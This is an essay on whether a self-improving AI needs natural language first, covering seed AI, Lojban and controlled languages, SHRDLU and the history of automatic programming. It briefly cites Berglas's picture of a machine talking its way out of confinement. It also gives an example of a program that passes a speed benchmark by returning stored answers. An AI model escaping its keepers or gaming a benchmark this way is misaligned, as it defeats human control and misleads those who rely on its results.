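# Whether an AI system must understand human language before it can improve its own programs

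## The claim and the argument for it

Whether an AI system must understand human language before it can improve its own programs is mostly a question about which ability comes first. People speak for years before they write code. A machine might learn to program first, since a programming language has a small vocabulary with fixed meanings, and a computer can run a program and check the result without knowing English. Some writers have concluded that a system could begin to rewrite itself before it could follow a conversation, and learn to converse later. Others think that any system able to improve itself very far would have had to master language along the way. If the first group is right, how well a machine talks doesn't show how close it is to improving itself.

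### Program synthesis, self-improvement and seed AI

Program synthesis, called automatic programming in older work, is the automatic production of a program from a description, examples or a formal specification. A formal specification states in logic or code what the program must do. For a sorting program, it might require that the output hold the same items as the input and that no item be larger than the one after it. A synthesis system searches for code that meets both conditions, and a machine can confirm that the code meets them. Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguish this from self-programming. They liken automatic programming to compiling, because the specification already contains everything the program will do. A self-programming system starts with a set of basic actions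 and a goal, and combines the actions into a program that should reach the goal, working out the details as it runs and drawing on its own experience.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself and the improvement makes it better at improving itself again. A program that halves its own running time has improved itself once, but if it is no better at finding the next improvement, the process ends there. Thórisson and colleagues sort self-programming systems into levels. At level one, a system builds programs only from the primitive actions its designers gave it. At level two, it also makes new primitives. At level three, it can change the principles by which it does either of these things, so a gain in one round can alter the method of the next. They also caution that a system that can program itself has more ways to go wrong than an ordinary one, and may well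 do worse without good principles to guide it.

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, later started from Good's paragraph in a study of how fast such "cognitive reinvestment" would grow.

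Seed AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to understand, modify and improve itself. Its builders try to give it only the abilities it needs to develop the rest. Good (1962) proposed a similar approach three years before his famous paper. He would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then "educate it and teach it its own construction" before asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good does not say in this passage what language the machine would be taught in, and the later dispute begins roughly there.

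### The claim as its proponents put it

Mark Friedenbach, a bitcoin developer who did AI research privately, stated the claim most clearly in a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong. He was commenting on *Will AGI surprise the world?*, a post of 21 June 2014 answering Yudkowsky's *After critical event W happens, they still won't believe you*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle the range of intellectual tasks that people do.) Friedenbach had been arguing that a well-funded team could build a seed AI within a few years. He wrote that his design had no natural-language components. People would load its first goals and debug it through a custom language, "a cross between vocabulary-limited Lojban and a strongly typed functional programming language".

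Lojban is a constructed human language based on predicate logic, with a community of speakers. In a strongly typed functional programming language, the programmer builds everything out of functions, and the computer checks that each function receives the kind of input it accepts. A machine can work out the structure of a sentence in either language without guessing. A cross between them would be a restricted interface, which in this reference means a channel for instructing a system using only a limited vocabulary and grammar with fixed meanings.

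Friedenbach put about a dozen general methods for finding patterns in data behind that interface, along with an architecture to join them, an internal language for representing almost anything, and basic scaffolding in place of the rest. The system would be slow at first and would spend much of its time searching its memories for ways to improve its own processes. He deliberately left out language because he had removed from the design whatever he thought the remaining parts could rebuild. He had looked at the best language processing of the day, including IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, and thought a less capable seed AI could rediscover all of it given enough time and resources.

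Friedenbach's comment states his position clearly but offers very little evidence for it. He never published the design because he thought it would be a blueprint for a dangerous machine, and other commenters pointed out that nobody could then find his mistakes. He estimated that the work would take two years with unlimited resources, or three to four years in a basement with the right people.

The AI developer Goertzel (2005) made an earlier and milder version of the claim in *Lojbanic AI and the Chaotic Committee of Sub-Bens*, after trying English first. He wanted less than Friedenbach did, only an easier first language for the machine, with ordinary language to follow. He described a program called INLINK, which showed a user several readings of each typed sentence until the user confirmed the right one, and then turned the sentence into logical expressions for his AI system Novamente.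 Even "Ben likes the Dead Kennedys" produced complicated output, when the reasoning module needed a single relation between Ben and the band. The rules for simplifying such output grew in number but never covered every case. He judged that Lojban would cut this work by "one or two orders of magnitude", and that once the system had got beyond the level of a preschool child, it could generalise from its first language to any other. He had been studying Lojban for a week when he wrote this, so the figure is an informed guess.

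Berglas (2008, revised 2012) reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* without discussing language as a condition. His argument starts from the human brain, which proves that intelligence is physically possible. If people build a machine about as intelligent as themselves, it must be able to understand a copy of itself and therefore improve it. The copy is slightly smarter and makes a better copy in turn, and the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction. On this account, the machine's programming ability has to reach human level. Berglas thought this was less remote than it sounds, because he considered planning a sequence of actions essentially the same task as writing a program, and computers were already far better than people at scheduling. He also estimated that the genetic difference responsible for the gap between human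 and chimpanzee intelligence might amount to 0.01 megabytes of data, and inferred that a few clever insights might solve the whole problem quite suddenly.

In his paper, he treats language as a sign of progress. He cites SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's early-1970s program that answered typed questions about a world of toy blocks, and he uses speech recognition to estimate the brain's computing power. In his account, skill with people comes later. A machine locked in a room would talk its way out only after it had become far more intelligent than its keepers.

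Berglas sets the threshold at a computer "about as good at programming computers as people are", but he does not say whether programming includes finding out what somebody wants, which takes up part of a human programmer's working day. If it does, reaching the threshold requires a good deal of language understanding, but if programming begins only once an exact specification exists, it may require hardly any. The rest of the argument depends heavily on which reading is meant.

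### The intuition on the other side

A participant in another LessWrong discussion, on estimating when AI will arrive, took the contrary view. They argued that a system able to improve itself substantially must predict its environment and interact with it well. People make up a large part of that environment, at least until the system can do without them, so it would have to solve the problem of natural language and talk to them. The participant admitted that this was to some extent "just weak intuition", drawn from a very small sample of known minds.

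The reply was that radically different kinds of mind are possible, and that the best architecture for self-improvement is unlikely to be close to a human one. That seems right about the best possible design, but the designs that matter are the ones human engineers are likely to find, and those engineers have mostly had human minds to copy. The original objector asked whether anyone could estimate the odds of people inventing a self-improving program unlike a human mind. The other party was not sure, and neither offered a method.

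Friedenbach's critic in *Will AGI surprise the world?* proposed a more concrete test, which was whether the system could write a correct FizzBuzz program from a description in English. (FizzBuzz is a beginners' exercise in printing the numbers in order, with "Fizz" in place of multiples of three and "Buzz" in place of multiples of five.) Another commenter objected that the exercise looks basic only because people are naturally good at dealing with other people, and that an AGI might be more like an alien that makes a lot of progress before it can understand human speech. The critic then conceded that an early AGI need not understand natural language. He still held that an AGI must by definition be good at the kind of thinking people are good at, and compared its position to first contact with an undiscovered civilisation. Friedenbach wanted a weaker definition, under which the system need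 not be good at any given task as long as it can become good at the task when its goals require it and it has suitable inputs and enough processing power.

Good's 1965 paper differs somewhat from both camps. Three of its section titles concern meaning, and Good held that anyone constructing an artificial intelligence will have to "represent meaning in some physical form". He reasoned that economy matters in any engineering project, that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely be extremely expensive, and that brains themselves came to embody meaning for the sake of economy. This counts against the idea that a program could improve itself by manipulating symbols without representing what they stand for. It does not show that the program must understand English, because a system with a usable internal model of its own memory, processor and test results already represents meaning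 in that sense.

### The five premises

Neither Friedenbach nor Berglas wrote the argument out in steps. Put in order, it needs five premises to reach the conclusion that a system without natural language understanding could start a process of self-improvement and carry it through to general intelligence:

1. The goal can be stated exactly.
2. Programming does not need full language.
3. The improvements compound.
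4. Missing language can be learned later.
5. Programming is enough to advance AI.

A system that improves its own programs needs an evaluator, meaning a test, score or proof check that decides whether a proposed change counts as an improvement. Without one, it has nothing to work towards. If the system cannot understand ordinary language, it can only use an evaluator that somebody has written down exactly. The techniques that Thórisson and colleagues survey all represent goals formally, as states to reach, values to optimise, statements to make true or functions to approximate. The researchers argue, however, that what designers specify at the start will not be enough for open-ended problems, and that a general system must keep learning how the world behaves and how its own actions change it.

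The argument depends on its second premise. It matters a great deal whether writing good code draws on the understanding people use in conversation or on what Yudkowsky has imagined as a sense for code. Friedenbach's critic thought the difficulty lay deeper than the choice of programming language. He wrote that letting a program treat its own code as data is trivial, and that programmers had been able to do it in Lisp for decades, but that making a machine reason about the code is the hard part.

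Without the third premise, a system could improve itself and then stop improving. An optimising compiler can compile itself and come out faster, but the faster compiler finds no better optimisations than the slow one did. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter thought that Rice's theorem would obstruct more ambitious self-improvement. The theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour, so a system could not always prove that a change to its core was an improvement. Another commenter answered that many particular cases can still be decided. Like a programmer, a system could look for a plausible change, try to prove it safe, and move on if the proof took too long. He thought a moderately clever random search with a theorem prover, a time limit and a benchmark might even yield a steady stream of useful optimisations, though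 he did not call this likely. No part of that process requires English. But the third premise requires improvement to accelerate, which a steady stream of optimisations would not achieve. Berglas imagines HAL, the computer from the film *2001*, finding 10,345 errors in its own code on the first pass and only 234 on the second. He adds that HAL's improvements continue, but the falling number of errors is a poor illustration of a chain reaction.

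If the fourth premise is false, the system could become a very capable programmer and still understand almost nothing that people have written. It might rewrite itself many times and still lack the general ability claimed in the conclusion. This premise is what allows a builder to leave out language on purpose, and Friedenbach's weaker definition of AGI depends entirely on it.

The fifth connects better programs to better AI. Progress in the field might also need experiments, data, new chips and the cooperation of the people who own those things. In that case, a system confined to code would get faster at work that was no longer limiting progress.

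One system has to satisfy all five premises at once, which is harder than finding separate systems that satisfy two or three. The compiler that compiles itself easily meets the first two. Meeting one premise can also make another harder to meet. A narrower goal is easier to state exactly, but reaching it is less likely to advance AI in general.

### Three versions of the claim

The sentence "an AI does not need language to improve itself" can have several meanings, and people arguing over it often defend one meaning and attack another.

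On the weakest reading, the claim is that the idea of a self-improving program does not logically imply that the program understands human language. One coherent design for a program without that understanding would be enough to establish this. Thórisson and colleagues define self-programming in terms of actions, goals, programs and experience, without mentioning human language, and even Friedenbach's critic conceded the point for an early AGI. The concession does little to weaken his position, because the weak reading would hold even if such a design took a thousand years to build.

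A stronger reading is that language is not needed in practice, so people with realistic amounts of money, time and knowledge could build a self-improving system without it. The five premises then have to be true of machines somebody could actually make. Goertzel's estimate of the work Lojban would save supports this reading, at least as a reason to leave English until later. However, language may be the easiest source of everything else a system needs to know. *Building AGI Using Language Models*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's model GPT-3, distinguishes language modelling from chess and Go on these grounds, saying that natural language encodes information about the world. A builder who leaves language out must get that information in some other way or show that the system can do without it, and Friedenbach's comment doesn't explain in any detail how to do either.

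On the third reading, the claim is a forecast that the first system to improve itself will lack language. Commercial pressure always made this doubtful. When a colleague suggested Lojban to Goertzel in 1998, he set the idea aside because nobody else on the team spoke it and he could see few products in it. The funding he found in 2003 and 2004 paid for software that processed English. Friedenbach himself allowed for another route, the simulated brain of a neuroscientist with access to its own source code, which would presumably know a human language from the start. One of his opponents, who had been in a doctoral programme in machine learning and language processing, expected progress in language processing to eventually solve the hardest problems. The systems that write much of their developers' code in 2026 are language models, and they acquired human language before they took any part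 in improving AI. This refutes the forecast but does not affect the other two readings.

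## What counts as a restricted language, and what full understanding adds

Friedenbach wanted to instruct his seed AI in something between Lojban and a programming language. That is one point on a range from formal specifications to unrestricted speech, which people can follow only with context and a great deal of background knowledge. Controlled natural languages lie in between. Their designers limit the words and grammar of a human language so that sentences have little or no ambiguity.

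Kuhn's *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2015) describes 100 controlled versions of English, the oldest from 1930. Kuhn considers it slightly inaccurate to call them subsets of English, since many bend its grammar a little or add brackets and colours. Their purposes differ widely. Caterpillar designed one so that mechanics who spoke no English could read its service manuals after 30 lessons. Engineers at Ford write assembly instructions in another, and a computer calculates the labour times from the text.

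### Four scales

Kuhn rates languages from 1 to 5 on precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity. Ordinary English and propositional logic, which joins whole statements with words like "and" and "not", are at opposite ends of all four scales.

Precision is how far a reader can get the meaning from the text alone. In class 3, a machine can interpret sentences reliably, but only with heuristics, background knowledge or feedback from the user. In class 4, a formal grammar turns each text into a logical representation, or a small set of them, though a program may need more axioms to deduce much. In class 5, each text has exactly one meaning, and fixed rules determine what follows from it.

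Expressiveness is the range of things people can state in the language. A class 3 language has "every", relations between things, if-then rules and negation. Class 4 adds general statements about properties and relations themselves, and class 5 covers anything one person can communicate to another. Naturalness measures how easily speakers of the base language can read a text without training. Simplicity depends on the length of an exact description of the grammar and semantics. That description fits on a single page for a class 5 language, while nobody can describe languages in classes 1 and 2 exactly.

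| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Basic English (850 root words) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Attempto Controlled English | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Lojban (an estimate, not Kuhn's) | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 at best |
| COBOL (a programming language) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| First-order logic | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

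Attempto Controlled English began in 1996 as a language for software specifications. It allows sentences such as "Every continent that is not Antarctica contains at least 2 countries", which any English speaker can read and a program can translate unambiguously into first-order logic. Longer texts become clumsy, and the language has no direct way to make general statements about properties. An instruction to preserve every property of a program that its users rely on would therefore be awkward to write.

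Kuhn's definition excludes Lojban, because a controlled natural language must be based on exactly one natural language, but Lojban's place on his scales is still fairly easy to estimate. Enthusiasts began Lojban in 1987 as the successor to Loglan, a language invented to study whether grammar shapes thought. Its basic words are predicates with numbered places. *Viska* relates someone who sees to something seen, so *mi viska le blanu* means "I see the blue thing". Speakers have translated *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* into Lojban, which suggests high expressiveness, but an English speaker who hasn't studied it can't read it.

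Lojban has an exact grammar, but its meanings can still be ambiguous. When a speaker puts the word for "heart" before the word for "pain", the grammar shows which word modifies which, but not whether the pain is in the heart or because of it. In answer to the question *Is there a language designed for use by both human and artificial intelligence?* (2017), someone who worked on Lojban counted about 1,300 basic predicates with fully specified arguments, but admitted that the semantics were still more ambiguous than the language's designers would like.

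More precise languages are usually less expressive. Across the 100 languages in Kuhn's survey, the rank correlation between precision and expressiveness is −0.66, where −1 would mean that a more precise language was always less expressive. Every fully expressive language in the survey is in precision class 1 or 2, below the level at which a machine can interpret a language reliably. Lojban may be an exception, but its users have to learn a new language and leave some relations open. Friedenbach's version, with its limited vocabulary and strict types, would presumably be more precise but somewhat less expressive.

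### Blocks and sums

Designers can restrict a language's subject instead of its grammar. Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, argued that nobody could separate a person's knowledge of language from the rest of their knowledge, and that giving a program all that knowledge was not feasible. He therefore limited SHRDLU to a tiny world with a table, a box, toy blocks and pyramids, and a simulated arm. Within that world, the program had a broad English grammar, routines for working out meanings, and a deductive system that made plans and answered questions.

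When Winograd asked for a big red block, SHRDLU first moved a green one off it. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two structures, and the program chose the one that made sense in the current scene. It kept track of what "it", "that" and "then" referred to over dozens of exchanges, and could explain why it had moved something. Winograd also defined a steeple for it as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and it could then build one on request.

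SHRDLU stopped as soon as it reached an unknown word. Asked whether a pyramid could support another pyramid, it replied that it didn't know, because the scene contained no example and it couldn't examine the procedures that determined what it could do. For self-improvement, this limit matters more than the size of its vocabulary, since a program could talk sensibly about blocks and still have no access to the code it would need to improve.

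Maas and Suppes (1985), in *Natural-language interface for an instructable robot*, came closer to programming. Their "robot" was a program that looked at symbols on a grid, and they taught it school addition and subtraction by typing instructions in English. A parser produced every structure its grammar allowed for an instruction. For "Continue looking at the next spot down adding and remembering until a bar appears", it produced the right structure and about fifteen wrong ones. Another program then penalized structures for obvious faults, such as joining a command to a statement with "or", and discarded the worse ones. Translation rules turned the remaining structures into LISP, which the robot ran.

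Unlike a compiler, the system accepted ambiguous instructions and tried to resolve the ambiguity during a test run. One procedure, for swapping two columns of digits, had a loop of 18 steps, and the English did not specify which of 19 possible places in the loop was the right one to check whether to stop. The robot worked through an example and, each time the stopping condition came true, asked the teacher whether to stop there, so the teacher did not have to analyse the program. The second query identified the correct place. This method works only where someone can recognise the right behaviour on sight, but it shows that a machine can begin to act on an instruction before the instruction is exact.

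The robot had to build every new procedure from its original primitive actions. It could not use a learned procedure as a step in a larger one, because learned procedures could not take arguments. Earlier lessons therefore did not make later ones easier, however many a teacher gave. In Thórisson and colleagues' terms, this is level one, where a system never adds to its primitives.

### The habitability problem

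Maas and Suppes, who had built the system, ran into another difficulty with a very simple procedure that copied the top row of a sum into the answer. Their first wording of one step used words missing from the grammar. They then tried "Look down one space until you see a bar". The program found several structures for this sentence but could translate none of them, because it classed "down" differently when the word came before "one space". "Look one space down until you see a bar" worked.

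Users cannot keep within a subset of a language when they don't know what it includes, which researchers on language interfaces call the habitability problem. Fluent speakers probably have the most trouble, since they have dozens of ways to phrase a request but don't know which ones a grammar leaves out. Written rules only partly help. Caterpillar gave its writers ten, including "Make positive statements", but dropped the language in 1982, partly because it could not enforce the rules in the documents people produced.

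A designer can instead show users the limits of the language. In Drafter-II, another system in Kuhn's survey, users do not type the text but start from an incomplete sentence and fill its gaps with choices the program offers, so they cannot write anything outside the language. The limits of programming languages are also clear, because nobody expects them to work like English and the computer rejects a malformed line. Friedenbach's custom language would have had the same advantage, at least for the few specialists who learned it.

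Developers of OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, argued over these options in 2012. In *Lojban + OpenCog*, Goertzel (2012) thought restricted English was harder than it looks. Without complex conjunctions and comparisons, people write strings of short sentences full of "it" and "they", and the machine has to work out what each pronoun refers to. Another participant, Russell Wallace, pointed to text adventure games, which had handled compound commands and pronouns on home computers, and to Inform 7, which lets writers create such games in restricted English. Goertzel accepted that restricted English works in a narrow domain, but said that a version for general use was an open research problem, whereas Lojban already existed.

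Lojban's weakness was instead that hardly anyone spoke it. Goertzel sketched a hybrid called Loglish, which used English words with Lojban's logical grammar, but by 2016, in *Replacing Relex2Logic with Relex2Lojban*, he saw no viable way to get a significant number of people to use Lojban. This is only a nuisance for Friedenbach's purpose, because a seed AI needs only a handful of instructors.

### Why full understanding looked as hard as intelligence

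Kuhn calls the automatic interpretation of ordinary language "AI-complete", meaning that no complete solution is in sight. Others usually use the term for the stronger claim that the problem is as hard as general intelligence, so a program that solved it could do any other intellectual task. The name imitates "NP-complete" in the theory of computation, where a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them. That equivalence has been proved for NP-complete problems, but the similar claim about language rests on examples.

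The best-known example comes from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he described a child finding the toy box he had been looking for, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that "pen" here means an enclosure for a small child, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A dictionary lists both senses but provides no way to choose between them. Bar-Hillel concluded that a translating machine would need something like a universal encyclopaedia, an idea he thought too fanciful to discuss.

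It is not obvious whether such knowledge is part of language. *Five Generations of MT*, a history of machine translation, gives the example that canoes go in rivers and not the other way round. One school would treat this as part of the meaning of "canoe", while another would call it a fact about the world. The philosophical difference may be small, but programmers build different systems depending on which view they start from.

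In a Winograd schema, changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to, although the grammar stays the same. For example, in "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," readers take "they" to be the councillors. If "feared" is changed to "advocated," readers take "they" to be the demonstrators. They use what they know about councils and protests to decide.

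A restricted language can avoid both puzzles. If it has separate words for the two kinds of pen, and a pronoun that can only refer to one thing, the writer has to supply the knowledge that resolves the ambiguity before the machine receives the sentence. Linas Vepstas, who had built a question-answering system for OpenCog, doubted that this removed the main obstacle. A program can easily work out who threw the ball from "John threw the green ball", but answering is much harder when the question and the known facts have quite different structures. Vepstas had begun writing rules by hand to convert one structure into another, and gave up after about half a dozen, when he saw that he would need thousands. He expected the same problem with Lojban. Goertzel largely agreed that this work would remain, and hoped to solve the problem first in Lojban, where parsing would not add to the difficulty.

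If fully understanding human language is as hard as general intelligence, a builder who requires it at the start has to solve the whole problem before self-improvement can begin. Self-improvement would then come too late to help create that intelligence. A restricted language seemed to avoid this problem, which is a large part of why it attracted people like Friedenbach. It let them postpone the hardest known problem and perhaps have the machine solve it.

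Language models have removed much of that motive. They had largely caught up with people on the standard collection of Winograd schemas by the early 2020s, and the models of 2025 and 2026 resolve such sentences routinely. Good scores on the famous examples are weak evidence, since the models' training text is full of those sentences and discussions of them. But the models also handle most of the new pronouns and ambiguous words that come up in ordinary use. By learning to predict text, they have largely absorbed Bar-Hillel's encyclopaedia. This doesn't settle whether language is AI-complete, because resolving pronouns is only part of understanding, but difficulty alone no longer gives a builder in 2026 a reason to leave language out.

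### The four jobs of language

Language has four possible uses for a self-improving system. People can use it to tell the system what goal to pursue. The system can learn from textbooks, papers, manuals and the comments in other people's code. It can also reason in language. Finally, it can use language to deal with people, whether to ask what they want, obtain equipment or persuade them.

A restricted interface limits only how people state the system's goal. A system that takes its orders in first-order logic could still read a library through another channel, think in any internal code, and write letters in good English. Friedenbach's design was more restricted. Its knowledge would have had to come from data other than text, at least at first, and its builders would have handled all its dealings with the outside world. An argument that people can state goals exactly therefore supports his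 choice of interface, but it does not show that the system could acquire knowledge or deal with the outside world without human language.

Language's role in reasoning is the easiest to confuse with its other roles. In *Comments and byte-compiled Lojban*, Lemmer-Webber (2015) asked whether a machine that really designed its own programs would still need variable names and comments, and thought it would need something similar. Without a record of why each piece of code exists, it would have to keep working out the purpose from the code, which takes a lot of work and is error-prone. She doubted that the record would be in English and suggested a compact, machine-readable form of Lojban. The note is short and speculative, but it makes the useful point that a self-improving program may need a language for its own purposes without needing one that people speak. Evidence from people and from language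 models can help answer the separate question of whether such a program needs words at all to reason about code.

### Three requests, written three ways

To show the differences, the table gives three requests, each written as a formal specification, in a controlled English similar to Attempto, and in ordinary English.

| Request | Form | Wording | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | Formal | *out* is a permutation of *in*, and date(*out*[i]) ≤ date(*out*[i+1]) for every adjacent pair | The order of records with equal dates; the reason for sorting |
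| | Controlled | The output contains every record of the input and no other record. If a record X has an earlier date than a record Y then X precedes Y. | How many copies of a repeated record to keep; definitions of "earlier" and "precedes" |
| | Ordinary | Sort these records. | Which field to sort by, and in which direction |
| Speed up | Formal | new(x) = old(x) for every input x, and time(new, B) < time(old, B) on benchmark B | Speed outside B; memory use; readable code |
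| | Controlled | The new program returns the same output as the old program for every input. The new program finishes every test in less time than the old program. | Which tests, which machine and which clock; the same side effects as above |
| | Ordinary | Make this program faster. | How much faster, on what work and at what cost |
| Improve | Formal | score(new, T) > score(old, T) on test set T | Every ability that T does not measure |
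| | Controlled | The new system is more intelligent than the old system. | Any definition of "more intelligent" |
| | Ordinary | Make this system more intelligent. | Any agreed way to check the result |

With sorting, the losses are small and easy to repair. One more line of logic would keep records with equal dates in their original order. The ordinary version is incomplete, but a clerk who looked at the records would probably guess the right field. If two fields seemed plausible, the clerk could ask.

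The request for speed is harder to specify. A program that recognised the benchmark inputs and returned stored answers would meet the formal specification, even if it became slower on everything else. A human colleague would know without being told that nobody meant this, and that the program should not use ten times the memory or become impossible to maintain. An engineer can add a condition for each of these requirements, but only if somebody has thought of it.

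The controlled sentence about intelligence is grammatical and has a clear structure. A parser could turn it into a relation between two systems, more-intelligent(new, old), but the language does not determine when that relation holds. Kuhn deliberately leaves this problem out of his precision scale, because every language, formal or natural, has to connect its symbols to the world. Translating the sentence into Lojban would not help. The ordinary version at least lets a human listener draw on some shared idea of intelligence, though two listeners might well disagree about whether a given change had increased it. Only the formal version gives the system an evaluator it can run by itself, but it replaces intelligence with whatever someone chose to put in T.

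## Whether the goal can be stated without knowledge of the world

Premise 1 requires somebody to write down exactly what counts as an improvement, because a system without human language cannot work it out from a conversation. The main reason to doubt that anyone can do this is the history of automatic programming, a strong field within AI until about 1980 that then largely disappeared. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports an explanation that the computer scientist Lou Steinberg gave him privately. Steinberg thought that if a specification is substantially simpler than the program a person would write in a high-level language, understanding it takes arbitrary knowledge of the real world.

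### Steinberg's objection

Hall states the objection in one sentence of a footnote, without the reasoning, which is probably as follows. A specification saves work only if it is much simpler than the program. Otherwise, writing the specification is itself programming. But the finished program determines what happens in every case that can arise. A much shorter text cannot cover them all, so whatever turns it into a program has to supply the missing decisions. Knowledge of programming supplies some of them, such as how to store a list. The rest depend on what the program is for. Since a program can be for anything, nobody can list in advance the facts the system will need.

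Suppose a company asks for a program that pays every employee on the last working day of the month. Working days differ between countries and sometimes between regions. Someone who joined on the 14th should get part of a month's pay, and the family of someone who died on the 20th is still owed money. The request also leaves out tax. A payroll clerk would fill in nearly all of these details without noticing. A system that knew only about programming might send everyone on the list a full month's salary on the 30th. That would satisfy most readings of the request, but it would soon get the company into legal trouble.

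Requests can also have solutions that nobody wants. If a hotel asks for a booking program that never gives two customers the same room on the same night, a program that refuses every booking satisfies the request. The hotel can add that the program must accept a booking whenever a room is free, but then somebody has to define whether a room is "free" if one guest leaves at eleven and the next arrives at ten.

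The builder can answer Steinberg by writing the missing facts into the specification, including the holiday calendar, the tax tables and the rules for people who leave. This works, and people build payroll software more or less this way. However, the specification then grows towards the size of the program and becomes about as hard to write as the code. A short specification avoids that work, but understanding it takes knowledge of the world.

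This claim does not hold for all programs. "Given a whole number that is not prime, find two smaller whole numbers whose product it is" completely specifies a factoring program. It is far shorter than any good factoring program and requires no knowledge beyond arithmetic. The sorting specification discussed earlier is similar. Both specifications state which result is wanted and leave open only how to compute it. Steinberg's objection applies where people outside the computer determine what is right, so its force against premise 1 depends on whether self-improvement is more like payroll or factoring.

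### What the builders of automatic programmers found

Researchers who tried to automate ordinary programming mostly ended up close to Steinberg's view. In *Automatic Programming* (1988), Rich and Waters attacked what they called the cocktail-party description of the field, in which an end user writes a brief requirement and a system that "only needs to know about programming" turns it into an efficient program. They restated their criticisms in *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992).

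Rich and Waters give the counterexample of a large company that needs a new accounting system. A manager with only a rudimentary knowledge of accounting writes a short, vague request. An accounting expert expands it into a detailed requirement that other accountants could judge. A systems analyst, who has to understand both fields, translates that into a specification in programming terms, and a programmer writes the code. Someone who knows nothing about programming never gives instructions directly to someone who knows nothing about accounting. They explain that people can only be brief with a listener who knows at least as much about the subject as they do, because the listener has to fill in whatever they leave out.

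Rich and Waters also argued that no requirement is ever complete. One could describe a cash machine withdrawal as a customer inserting a card, entering a password, choosing an account and selecting an amount, but this leaves out the layout of every screen, the protection of stored passwords against fraud inside the bank, and the right response to every possible fault in the machine or the communication lines. The bank also wants the code to be efficient, readable and cheap to produce, and it can hardly say beforehand how much of one it would give up for another. Some people compared requirements to legal contracts, but Rich and Waters answered that contracts only work when both parties act in good faith, and that against an adversary there is "no practical limit to what needs to be said".

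Barstow (1984), in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, examined software that people used every day. He worked at a laboratory of the oil-services company Schlumberger, whose programs took readings from instruments in a borehole and estimated how much water and oil the surrounding rock contained. The programs were 50 to 200 pages of FORTRAN. About a quarter of the code that did the calculating dealt with the central equations, and the rest handled special situations, such as a result in which water filled more than 100% of the space available to it. Barstow concluded that such programs are hard to write because of the knowledge they draw on, rather than because of algorithm design, the focus of most research on automatic programming.

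One of his examples shows that even a complete set of equations may not be enough. He wanted a program to estimate the proportions of clay, silt, quartz and two kinds of water in a rock, and he had seven equations in seven unknowns. An algebra system could solve these and turn the solution into code. But analysts know that two of the equations are only rough approximations, so they prefer to work out the solid materials first, using the better instruments. That leaves four equations in five unknowns, which have no unique solution. Silt is essentially ground-up quartz and produces the same readings, so the analysts treat the two as one material and separate them later. This leaves four equations in four unknowns. A system that knew only mathematics would have produced a valid but worse program from the original equations.

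Barstow's group had also built a working system, φ0. Analysts described a model of the rock to it using menus, icons and their standard symbols, and it wrote a program to test the model. The system was never widely used, mainly because it accepted only equations and the analysts also needed other constructs, such as conditions and sequences of steps. But it contained some knowledge of its subject without understanding English. Strictly speaking, then, Steinberg's objection is about knowledge, and it leads to natural language only if a builder has no other practical way to supply that knowledge. Specialists can enter the knowledge by hand for one narrow field, but human writing is the obvious source for arbitrary knowledge.

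In *A Global View of Automatic Programming*, Robert Balzer (1973), at the University of Southern California, started from a simpler picture, in which the user would describe the problem entirely in the terms of its own field, separately from the internal part of the solution. Balzer, Goldman and Wile (1977), in *Informality in Program Specifications*, looked at many specifications written in ordinary language. These differed from formal ones mainly in consisting of partial descriptions, which readers completed from the context. The researchers built a prototype that tried to do the same. If the context allowed only one reading, the prototype adopted it. If the context allowed several, it asked the user, and if it allowed none, the description was inconsistent with what came before.

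A companion paper, *Meta-Evaluation as a Tool for Program Understanding*, remarked that people always construct a formal specification from an informal one. Balzer (1985), in *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, then included the informal stage in the definition of the field. An automatic programming system needs a way to acquire the specification and a way to check whether it is the one the user intended. Exactness does not help with the second task, since a formal text can be perfectly clear and still describe the wrong program. In Friedenbach's design, the builders would have had to do this checking themselves.

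### Exact notation or free English

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a note from the late 1970s, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that formal notation helps the people who complain about it. Some programmers blamed the machine for strictly obeying instructions that contained obvious mistakes, and hoped for more sensible machinery. Others proposed machines that would take instructions in people's native languages and so do more of the work. Dijkstra doubted that this would make life easier for anyone. A formal text has to obey a few simple rules, and he thought these rules excluded a great deal of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in ordinary language. As an example, he said that Greek mathematics got stuck because the Greeks did it in words and pictures.

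This is a good argument for making the company write out its payroll rules in full, since doing so exposes questions that are easy to miss in the English sentence. But somebody still has to know about holidays and tax. With exact notation, the builder needs this knowledge instead of the machine. Friedenbach's custom language also depends on the builder knowing what the machine does not.

Stephen Wolfram, creator of the programming language Mathematica, once considered programming in English hopeless. In *Programming with Natural Language Is Actually Going to Work* (2010), he reported growing more and more optimistic while working on a new version of Mathematica that turned short English requests into code. He had expected vagueness to be a serious problem, with users routinely choosing between several candidate programs by looking at test examples, but this was quite rare. A request usually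 had an "obvious" interpretation, which the system could put first, with the others a click away.

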